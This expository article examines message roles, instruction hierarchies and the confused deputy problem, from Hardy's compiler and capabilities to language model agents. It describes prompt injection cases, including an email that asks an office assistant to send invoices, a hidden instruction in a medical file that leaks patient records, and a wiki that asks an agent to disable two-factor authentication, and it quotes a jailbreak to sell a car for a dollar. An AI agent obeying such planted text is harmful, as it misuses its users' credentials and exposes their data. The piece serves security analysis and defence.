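# Message roles and the confused deputy problem in language model agents

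## Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. The model receives standing instructions from the company behind the application, requests from the user, and content from web pages, documents and other programs. Each piece of text has a label called a message role, such as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Model developers train their models to give some roles' instructions more weight than others, and the rule for which role takes precedence in a conflict is called the instruction hierarchy.

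Roles matter for security because agents hold authority. An agent may have the password to a mailbox or the right to spend money, and a stranger who can get text in front of the model may be able to steer how the agent uses them. An agent steered this way is known in computer security as a confused deputy, which Norm Hardy described in 1988 as a program that uses authority it holds for one purpose to serve a request from someone who lacks that authority. Whether roles help prevent this problem or contribute to it depends on how they work mechanically and on the rules that model developers attach to them.

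### From messages to tokens

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are short units of text such as words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. Instructions and data arrive in the same sequence. Chat products add structure on top. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, defines the model's input as a conversation, which is a list of messages that each have a role and some content. A message can also name a recipient, such as a tool, and the model's own messages carry a flag that shows whether it has finished its turn.

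OpenAI's roles are `system` for messages from OpenAI, `developer` for the company that builds an application on the model, `user` for the person using that application, `assistant` for what the model generates and `tool` for the output of a program. OpenAI also describes `user` as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a user message may hold text that no user wrote.

The application assigns a role to each message to indicate where the text came from, and the model has to accept that label. A role is therefore only as reliable as the code that assigns it. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never generated. When a developer connects to the model directly, the model cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

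Before the model processes the list of messages, a short formatting routine called a chat template joins them into a single stream of tokens. The template marks the structure with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that ordinary text should never produce. One special token opens a message, the name of the role follows, and further special tokens mark where the content starts and stops. OpenAI's first Model Spec (May 2024, preserved in a copy hosted by DaoCloud) showed a layout of this kind, then discussed whole messages rather than token formats. OpenAI has kept to that choice, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that internal token formats may change while the behaviour the company wants stays the same. Because the published rules are written in terms of messages, experiments are needed to determine how reliably the model recovers the roles from the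 tokens it receives.

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the context, runs tool calls and stores the agent's state. A system or developer message lists the available tools and explains how to address them. When the model generates a message addressed to a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and calls the model again on the extended conversation. The cycle repeats until the model ends its turn. The model only writes requests in an agreed format. The harness, which holds the passwords and network connections, carries them out, for example by opening a web page or sending an email.

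The large providers represent message roles somewhat differently. The table compares OpenAI's message format with the interfaces to Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

| Content | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and developer instructions | `system` messages for OpenAI's own text, `developer` messages for the developer's | A `system` field beside the message list, which the developer fills | A `system_instruction` field beside the message list, which the developer fills |
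| User's text | `user` message | `user` message | `user` message |
| Model's output | `assistant` message | `assistant` message | `model` message |
| Tool output | Separate message with the role `tool` | Marked `tool_result` block inside a `user` message | Function-response part, usually inside a `user` message |

The meaning of "system" varies between companies. At Anthropic and Google the developer writes the system text, while under OpenAI's Model Spec only OpenAI does. OpenAI also used "system" for the developer's text until 2024, and the copy of the Model Spec at DaoCloud still explains "developer" as "formerly 'system'".

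The last row matters more because Anthropic's interface has no tool role. A web page the agent has fetched and a request the user has typed can both appear in messages with the role `user`, and the block type distinguishes them. Anyone who assumes that everything in a `user` message comes from the user will be wrong on Anthropic's interface, and OpenAI's catch-all definition allows the same mistake.

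### An assistant with a mailbox

An AI office assistant could search, read and send mail on an employee's behalf. Similar products exist. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects.

The employee asks the assistant to summarise the latest email from a supplier. The developer's message, already in the context, describes the job and lists the mail tools. The model generates a call to the reading tool. The harness uses the employee's credentials to fetch the email and returns the text as tool output. Most of the email is about delivery dates and a price change, but one line is a request to send past invoices to an address outside the company.

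The outcome depends on the tokens the model generates next. It may write a summary, or it may generate a search for invoices and then a call to the sending tool. A harness with no further checks will run those calls just as it ran the first one, because the employee's credentials cover them. The invoices then leave the company, although neither the employee nor the developer asked for them to be sent.

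This is prompt injection, in which text from an outside party gets a model to follow instructions that its developer and user did not give. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines it similarly, with the instructions coming from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares it to phishing. In one of its examples, which is close to the office case, a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and an attacker's message leads it to find bank statements in the mailbox and send them off. OpenAI advises users to make specific requests, because a broad request to review the mail and do whatever is needed makes it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the agent. The employee in the office did make a specific request, and being asked for a summary gives the agent no reason to send anything.

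The mechanism doesn't require malice, although OpenAI's definition presupposes it. The supplier's accounts department may have moved to a new mail provider and honestly want copies of its old invoices. An agent that sends them has still followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give it.

Jailbreaking, as practitioners usually call it, is a different attack, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer has set up a bot that sells cars at catalogue prices, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell one for a dollar. The conflict there is between the developer and a user whose instructions normally count, whereas the supplier is not a party to the office conversation. The two attacks can use identical wording, but a remedy for one may not prevent the other. Ranking developers above users protects the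 car dealer, but it leaves the invoices exposed unless the model also refuses to follow instructions in the email.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its version of the instruction hierarchy the chain of command. The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, the day of OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision groups the document around five values and, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported, places the chain of command under the value of faithfulness to human intent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked through the differences between the old and new texts and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". In the October 2025 edition OpenAI ranked the sources of instructions like this:

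1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that no message can override.
2. System: OpenAI's adjustable rules, in the Model Spec or in system messages.
3. Developer: developer messages, and defaults that developers can change.
4. User: user messages, and defaults that users can change.
5. Guideline: weak defaults that context alone can override.
6. No authority: assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted text, untrusted text, images or audio inside any other message.

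The model is supposed to apply the ranking in two steps. First, it collects candidate instructions from the Model Spec and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages, and gives each the level of the section or message that contains it. Then it discards any candidate that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. It follows the remaining instructions.

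A model would still follow the lowest-ranked instruction if nothing ranked above it conflicted. The employee never told the assistant to keep the invoices private, so if the supplier's line merely ranked last, the assistant would follow it. OpenAI's procedure instead gives the line no authority and treats it only as information about what the email contains. The model's own earlier messages also have no authority, so a model that has already announced it will send the invoices has no more reason to send them.

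Higher-level messages can, however, give authority to content that has none of its own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer quotes a customer's communication preferences in its message and tells the model to adapt its style to them but ignore anything about substance. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. In the correct reply, the model refuses the customer free shipping but ends with a thank-you.

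That delegation is explicit, as OpenAI's general rule once required. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to ignore tool output and quoted text unless a higher instruction "explicitly delegates authority" to it. The October 2025 text drops the word "explicitly" and recognises implicit delegation. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to obey the project's README file and the relevant comments in the code, without saying so.

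A coding agent probably wouldn't be useful if it ignored every instruction in a tool's output, so the model must decide which ones the user would want followed. OpenAI tells it to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases, it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently. The source also matters. An instruction file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

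Under these rules, the office case is easy if the employee asks only for a summary, because that request delegates nothing. If the employee instead asks the model to deal with the supplier's email, answering the supplier's reasonable requests becomes part of the job, and a request for copies of invoices is reasonable. The model should still check with the employee before sending them, because sending them is hard to undo. It reaches that decision by weighing the circumstances rather than from the email's role label, which is the same in both cases.

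A message's role label sometimes doesn't show whose instructions the message contains. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity into a message and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article has a postscript with an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers. Because the article is unquoted in a user message, the postscript has the user's authority on a literal reading. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, treat it as if the user had quoted it, and ask the user before acting on it. Developers can make these boundaries explicit by putting outside text in a block for untrusted text, if one is available, or otherwise in a structured format such as JSON.

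Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 edition have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. Some older examples have the same problem, such as one in which a compromised company wiki contains instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and make outsiders administrators. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, describes a better test from the new edition, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the payee's bank details have changed. This case is harder because bank details usually change for innocent reasons, but invoice fraud also relies on changing them.

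Mowshowitz notes two other changes in 2026 that are relevant to agents: manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk, and the principle of controlling side effects has moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly waive it.

All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec and that the document is usually up to three months ahead of them. On test scenarios spanning the whole document, OpenAI measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, all now older models. Those averages cover tone and personality as well as the chain of command, and they are a poor guide to how models behave when an attacker can keep rewording the email.

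### Anthropic's principal hierarchy

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, defines three kinds of principal, meaning parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build on Claude, roughly equivalent to developers in OpenAI's hierarchy. Claude should trust the three in roughly that order, but Anthropic says the hierarchy is not strict. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against them. For example, whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. Claude should also trust an operator less if its instructions are clearly harmful.

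Anthropic and OpenAI differ partly in emphasis. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the 2026 revision widened the gap. On tool output, the two companies take nearly the same position. Anthropic classes tool results, documents and search results as conversational inputs, which are not principals, and tells Claude to treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not obey them, but it should take into account that the email contains them when it decides what its principals would want. The office assistant's summary should therefore mention that the supplier wants old invoices sent to a new address, because the employee would want to know.

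Anthropic's approach to delegation is looser than the Model Spec's. An operator can raise the trust that Claude gives to users, up to the operator's own level. Anthropic specifies no comparable grant for documents and tool results. If a user asks Claude to carry out the steps in a document, the authority for each step comes from the user, and Claude has to judge how far the request extends. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, and what they send back counts as conversational input.

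Both companies address these rules to the model. In the office, the harness still holds a credential that can send any message the employee could send. The harness will run whatever call the model generates unless its builders add their own check, as OpenAI did for dots.

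## The confused deputy and the capability remedy

The office assistant's credential works for any email the model writes, no matter who prompted it. Programmers encountered the same arrangement decades earlier in software without AI. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, destroyed its owner's billing records even though every permission check had passed. This happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account nearly true, with inessential details changed.

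### Hardy's compiler

The compiler sat in a system directory named SYSX. The loss came about in five steps:

1. Tymshare's programmers changed the compiler so that it recorded which language features customers used. It wrote these statistics to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.
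3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user had come to know the billing file's name and supplied it.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

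Both programs worked as designed. The compiler wrote debugging output wherever the user asked, and the operating system let a licensed program write in its home directory.

Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that part of the compiler predated the directory, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

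The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and nobody changed it. It became wrong when someone gave the compiler a license for an unrelated purpose. To notice this, the programmers would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy thought that even then it was not clear what to do.

He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. A user who ran the compiler gave it the right to open the user's own files, and the license added the right to write in SYSX. The programmers meant the compiler to write the statistics under the license and the debugging output under the user's rights. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the operating system could not tell which right the compiler was relying on, and it allowed the request if either right covered it.

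To patch the problem, Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler chose the user's authority when it opened the debugging file, a request for BILL would fail. This fixes the case Hardy describes, but some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system controlled access to other things besides files, so the changes spread through the operating system. The rules for opening a file had also been growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Every clause that allowed more access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and every restriction broke programs that people were using legitimately.

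### Ambient authority and access-control lists

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up. File permissions on Unix systems such as Linux work this way. A program asks for a file by name, presents no credential, and gets either the file or an error. The home files license was also ambient, because it applied to any name in SYSX that the compiler passed on.

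Most systems check such requests against an access-control list, which records who may do what with a particular file. The main alternative is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names.

A single table can represent both designs. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for a file, and each cell lists the operations that the user or program may perform on the file. An access-control list is one column, kept with the file, and a list of capabilities is one row, kept with the program. At any moment the table holds the same information either way, so many people believed the two designs were equivalent.

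Miller and colleagues call this belief a myth, because the table leaves out how a program refers to a file and how rights change over time. An access-control list points from the file to its users, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name, which anybody can write down. A capability points from the program to the file, so one reference can both identify the file and carry the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no system of access-control lists can have it.

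In practice, the designs also differ in how finely they divide rights. Someone has to keep an access-control list up to date, so the lists usually name user accounts, which change slowly. Any program a person runs then gets all of that person's rights. A capability system can give each running program its own set of rights.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formalizes the argument against equivalence. It defines a small programming language with two sets of rules for running programs. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's rights when the program tries to write to a location. Under the capability rules, a program can never obtain a write reference that it has no right to use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that the access-control rules permit everything the capability rules permit, and more.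 For example, only access control lets a program store a reference to a location that it may not change.

### The compiler with capabilities

In Hardy's remedy, the compiler holds a capability for STAT from the start, and each user supplies a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler uses its own capability when it writes statistics and the user's when it writes debugging output. The compiler needs no file names, and the operating system doesn't have to work out which of several rights might justify a request.

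| What the compiler writes | With the home files license | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics to STAT | The license allows it | The compiler uses its own capability |
| Debugging output to the user's file | The user's rights allow it | The compiler uses the capability the user supplied |
| Debugging output to BILL | The license allows it, and the billing records are gone | The user has no capability for BILL to supply, so the compiler cannot write there |

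A user who held a capability for BILL could still have the compiler overwrite the file, but that user could already do so without the compiler.

Ordinary systems already contain a version of this design. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) compares two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, and `cp` opens the files itself. Because the user might name any file they can access, `cp` needs all of the user's authority over files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to the open files. `cat` needs no other access to do the job, although Unix still runs it with all the user's rights.

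A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, applies the same technique to the compiler. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor. This works only if the compiler has no broad license of its own. Hardy similarly reported that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages, and he thought capabilities had to be the foundation.

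Before building such a system, Hardy and his colleagues feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. Their systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability operating system KeyKOS, so he was reporting on his own company's product. His account of the compiler doesn't depend on this size comparison.

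### How a program obtains a reference

If holding a reference is enough to use a file, then security depends on who can get hold of references. Miller's work concerns object-capability systems, in which programs consist of objects, each a combination of code and stored references, and objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. *Robust Composition* lists four ways for an object to come to hold a reference, which the compiler can illustrate:

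- Initial conditions: the compiler may already hold a reference to STAT when the system starts.
- Parenthood: if the compiler creates a temporary file, it holds the only reference to that file at first.
- Endowment: a launcher that holds a reference to STAT can create a new compiler process and build the reference into it.
- Introduction: if the compiler and an output file both exist already, a program that holds references to both can send the compiler a message containing the reference to the file.

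A program has no other way to get a reference. As Miller puts it, "only connectivity begets connectivity". The user at Tymshare learned the name of the billing file, BILL, but under these rules the name would have been useless, because the user's programs had no reference to the file that they could pass on.

Introduction also requires that a program can already reach the program to which it passes a capability. The ticket analogy leaves this out, since people can hand a ticket to anyone they meet. Because of this requirement, a system can isolate an untrusted program by ensuring that no chain of references connects it to anything sensitive.

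The capability remedy assumes that programs cannot make up references. C++ breaks this assumption because it lets a program turn any number into a pointer to memory. Standard Java is also unsuitable, because its objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other.

### Permission, authority and least privilege

The references a program holds still don't determine all the effects it can cause. Suppose that one program may write to the system's password file and another may not, but the first writes whatever text the second sends it. Miller says that the second program lacks permission to write the file but has the authority to do so. Permission covers only what a program can do directly, while authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In these terms, Hardy's user lacked permission to write to BILL but had the authority to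 overwrite it, because the compiler would do so on request.

A security review that checks only permissions will miss such cases. Miller sets out what a review should check instead, using a chain of sets in which each contains the one before:

EP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EP is the set of permissions that programs will eventually have, and EA is the authority they will eventually have. Nobody can calculate EA in general, because it depends on what every program will do. TA is an upper limit on EA that assumes any program might pass on anything it can reach. BA is a tighter limit that accounts for how some well-understood programs behave. If "the user can change BILL" is absent from TA or BA, it is also absent from EA, and the billing file is safe from that user. TA is easy to work out but rules out many harmless arrangements. BA rules out fewer, but it is reliable only if the reviewers are right about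 how those programs behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for these ideas, which Miller had defined informally.

Programmers can also use the gap between permission and authority to revoke or limit access. A capability by itself gives full and permanent access, and critics have argued that capability systems therefore cannot revoke it, although David Redell had described a way to do so in 1974. Instead of handing over a reference to a file, a program hands over a reference to a small forwarding object, known as a caretaker, which relays messages to the file until its owner switches it off. The recipient then still has permission to use the caretaker, but the permission no longer has any effect. A similar forwarder could relay only some messages, such as those that let Hardy's compiler add entries to STAT but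 not erase any.

A caretaker works only if the object behind it never hands out a direct reference to itself. If programmers can't rely on that, they can use a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes in either direction with its own caretaker. A single switch turns off all the caretakers.

These techniques serve the principle of least privilege, which is older than Hardy's article. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

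The home files license broke the principle of least privilege, since the compiler needed to write to one file and could write to a whole directory. Permission to write only to STAT would have protected the billing records. But a user could then have named STAT as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics, and Hardy notes that any solution has to protect that file too. Miller and colleagues retell the story with a compiler that writes the bills itself and so needs access to BILL. In their version the compiler has no surplus privilege to remove, but the user can still cause it to misuse its legitimate access and destroy the file.

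Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. They add that this needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Tymshare's operating system did check, and it correctly identified the compiler as the source of the request, but it had no record that the file name came from someone else. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings about where trouble may lie, and did not claim that following them makes a system secure.

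*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) points out that the principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. A program that holds few permissions may still have a great deal of authority if other programs will act for it.

### Cross-site request forgery

A web browser can be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. When someone logs in to a website, the site usually stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. A draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes cookies as a form of ambient authority that the browser attaches to requests by default.

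Suppose a customer logs in to a bank and then opens a malicious page in the same browser. Code on the page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the bank finds a valid login and makes the transfer. This attack, called cross-site request forgery, works without the attacker ever seeing the cookie. Bill Zeller explained in a blog post, which Schneier quotes in *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, that websites typically verify that a request came from an authorised user's browser without verifying that it came from the user.

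The browser is the deputy here. It holds the customer's authority at the bank and also runs code from any page the customer opens. The malicious page supplies the address of the request, as Hardy's user supplied the name of the billing file, and the cookie corresponds to the license. Barth (2010) defines the attack as disrupting the customer's session with the site by injecting requests through the browser.

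Most remedies give the website more information about where a request came from, or withhold the cookie when the request came from another site. The IETF draft lets a site mark a cookie as "same-site", so that browsers leave it off requests that other sites start. Websites can also check the request's Referer header, which gives the address of the page the request came from. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a paper that found shortcomings in three major defences, concluded that the header could work well in principle. However, the paper also reported that networks widely blocked the header for privacy reasons in an experiment with 283,945 displays of an advertisement.

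Defenders of capabilities think that checking the sender is the wrong fix. *ACLs Don't* (Tyler Close, 2009) argued that access-control lists cannot decide correctly when more than two parties interact, because the information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass from one party to the next. In a debate on a web standards mailing list, Close applied this argument to cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), in which a site learns which other site a request came from. Suppose a photo-printing site receives the address of a picture from a second site and puts it into a request to a storage service. The service identifies the printing site as the sender and applies that site's rights, even though the second site chose the picture and could have chosen one that only the printing site may access.

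Miller wrote in the same debate that checking the origin "merely postpones" the confused deputy problem "one level" and creates second-order confused deputies. Close's alternative is the web-key, a web address that carries the right to use whatever it points to, so a site can share only what it can access itself.

Cookies nevertheless remain in wide use, according to *Cookies*, the draft of the new cookie standard (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), which also acknowledges that they have many historical flaws that weaken security and privacy.

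### Deputies that rightly hold their capabilities

Capabilities stop an outsider from directing a deputy to a resource that the outsider has no right to use. They do much less when the outsider influences how the deputy uses a capability it already holds. In Hardy's repaired system, a user could still ruin the usage statistics by compiling the same strange program ten thousand times. The compiler would be using its own capability for STAT as its programmers intended.

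Rajani and colleagues proved that this limit is general. They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for each protected location, the attacker cannot affect what ends up there, or could have written the same value there directly. They then showed that capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler, where the attacker supplies the reference to the target, but not attacks in which the deputy already has the reference.

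In one of their examples, a deputy copies a value from a location the attacker controls into a protected one. They liken this to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a web server to run harmful commands on a database that the server is entitled to use. In another example, the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker sets. The attacker determines which number is written without supplying the number or the location.

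Rajani and colleagues did find conditions under which capabilities prevent every attack of this kind. Trusted code must not contain write references to the protected locations that an attacker is interested in, or be able to find any in memory when the program starts. They say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They also proposed tracking provenance, which means labelling each value with the least trusted source that affected it and blocking writes of untrusted values to protected locations. When the labels also account for values that influence which branch a program takes, as in the case of 41 and 42, this prevents all the attacks in their small language, but the program does more work as it runs.

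The definition counts nearly any outside influence on a protected location as an attack, but a compiler that charges by the size of the source code has to let customers influence their bills. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers endorse a piece of code, which exempts it from the definition. Someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable, since neither capabilities nor provenance labels can determine that.

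Careless programming can also bring back the original problem. Miller and colleagues warn that a deputy that tries each of its capabilities until one works is at risk of confusion even though it has no ambient authority. If Hardy's compiler accepted a file name from the user and tried its capabilities this way, a user could again name STAT. The compiler has to keep track of what each capability is for, which requires knowing the context in which it received each one. A capability that arrives as part of a request comes with that context.

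Gutmann (2015), replying on a cryptography mailing list under the subject line *Capability Myths Demolished*, objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice could demolish all sorts of "myths". His objection is about deployment, and it is partly right, since the web still runs on cookies and Unix programs still get all of their user's rights. It does not dispute the analysis of the compiler. Miller and colleagues could also point to working systems, including KeyKOS, its successor EROS and the programming language E. Unix file descriptors also come close to being capabilities, and users rely on them whenever they redirect a program's output.

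Proponents of capabilities concede that a deputy can still misuse the authority it holds, since no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. Removing ambient authority, they say, lets programmers avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee that they will. They claim only to rule out one common type of attack, in which a malicious party designates a resource it should not be able to reach, and the 2016 proofs do not refute that claim. To limit other kinds of misuse, they rely on keeping each program's authority small. Miller and Shapiro report that in their experience of object-capability programming, large reductions in authority "mostly happen naturally", because callers pass along only the references a task needs. For example, a compiler that can only append to STAT can still record misleading statistics, but it cannot erase the old ones or alter the billing records.

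## Whether a language model agent is a confused deputy

When the office assistant sends invoices because of a request in an email, it appears to misuse its authority as Hardy's compiler did. Testing this comparison requires distinguishing two things that people call privilege in an agent. Instruction privilege is how much a text's instructions may direct the model, which the text's role signals. Action authority is what the agent's tools and credentials allow it to do, regardless of who asked.

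### Instruction privilege and action authority

In the office, the supplier's email normally arrives as tool output, which has no authority under OpenAI's rules. The table shows the effect of three possible changes.

| Change | Instruction privilege of the supplier's email | Action authority of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The harness puts the email in a developer message | Rises from none to the developer's level | Search, read and send, as before |
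| The developer tells the model to ignore instructions in emails | None, as before, but with a reminder | Search, read and send, as before |
| The company swaps the credential for a read-only one | None, as before | Search and read only |

Moving the email to another role changes how likely the model is to generate a call to the sending tool, but not what the harness does with that call.

The security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with a mock medical assistant built on Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model. The assistant had a tool that returned a patient's history when given an ID number. Logged in as one patient, the testers requested another patient's history and got it. They then added a line to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the model refused the same request. But when they gave it a file that looked like a medical study and contained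 a hidden instruction, it disclosed the other patient's data again. In all these trials, the tool would have returned the record, and the system prompt affected only whether the model called the tool with the other patient's ID. Quarkslab then made the tool check the requested ID against the login session. After that, the hidden instruction failed even with the original, weaker prompt.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction with two graphs in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. One graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other shows where content came from and where it can flow. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs authority to read it and it is a source of text from strangers. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should check both graphs each time an agent tries to call a tool.

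### The argument, premise by premise

The case for calling the agent a confused deputy runs as follows:

1. The agent holds authority that some of its correspondents lack.
2. It acts on requests that reach it as text.
3. Its tool calls do not record on whose behalf it makes them.
4. Therefore, an outsider who can get text in front of the agent can borrow its authority.

Most useful agents hold authority that their correspondents lack. The supplier cannot read the employee's mail or send messages in the employee's name. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. An agent that can only search the public web is one exception. An agent limited to its user's own rights still holds authority that the supplier lacks. The limit stops the user from borrowing anything, but the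 supplier would want to borrow the user's rights.

Agents act on requests in text only some of the time. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file on every attempt, whereas models vary in how often they comply. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which planted text contained a request for a forbidden action, presented as necessary for the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the fifteen flagship models 19%. GPT-4o mini always attempted it, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. These are rates of attempts in a sandbox, and the test dates from June 2026 or earlier, so it leaves out the newest models.

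A score of zero shows that a model resisted the texts in the test, but an attacker can write other texts and send them repeatedly. The argument therefore still holds with the weaker premise that some text can get the agent to act, though it then shows only that an outsider can sometimes use the agent's authority.

Tool calls usually lack a record of who wanted them. A typical call contains the name of a tool and some values, such as an address and a list of attachments. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build harnesses. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but none checked by default whether a particular call with its values was allowed. In a trial with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code ran a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account.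 Mellafe Zuvic's checking program blocked the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had drawn up outside the model's reach.

The gap thus comes from defaults, and developers can close part of it by attaching the user's identity to each call. That was enough in Quarkslab's patient case, but in the office case the check would pass, because the session belongs to the employee, who has every right to send invoices. Nothing in the call shows that the address and the request came from the supplier's email. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The paper proposes that all authority in a chain of agents should trace back to a human grant, but the office case would meet this requirement too, since the employee did grant access to the mailbox.

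### Competing definitions

Whether the office case counts as a confused deputy depends partly on the definition. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The office case meets all four if the supplier is the "user".

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly. Under its definition, an agent is a confused deputy when it acts for an authenticated user who lacks permission for something the agent can reach, such as an employee who asks to see everyone's salary. The paper classifies the supplier's email as indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Both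 conditions must hold, because a cooking agent should follow a recipe's instruction to bake at a certain temperature even though the recipe is also an unauthenticated source.

The narrow definition is useful for sorting attacks, but it fits poorly with established usage. In cross-site request forgery, the malicious page is not an authenticated user of the bank either, yet the browser is a standard example of a confused deputy.

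Capability researchers use a different test. In a mailing-list thread begun by Miller (2026), *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Alan Karp defined the problem this way: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp complained that many people working on agent safety mistake the problem for a bug in the deputy, missing input checks or excess privileges. The supplier's email fits Karp's definition because it designates the old invoices. Other injections are less clear. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes web content that gets an agent to leak data over the network but doesn't specify the form of the request. The outsider influences what the agent does but may designate very little, much like the attacker in Rajani and colleagues' example who determines whether a program writes 41 or 42.

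### "Inherently confusable" deputies and SQL injection

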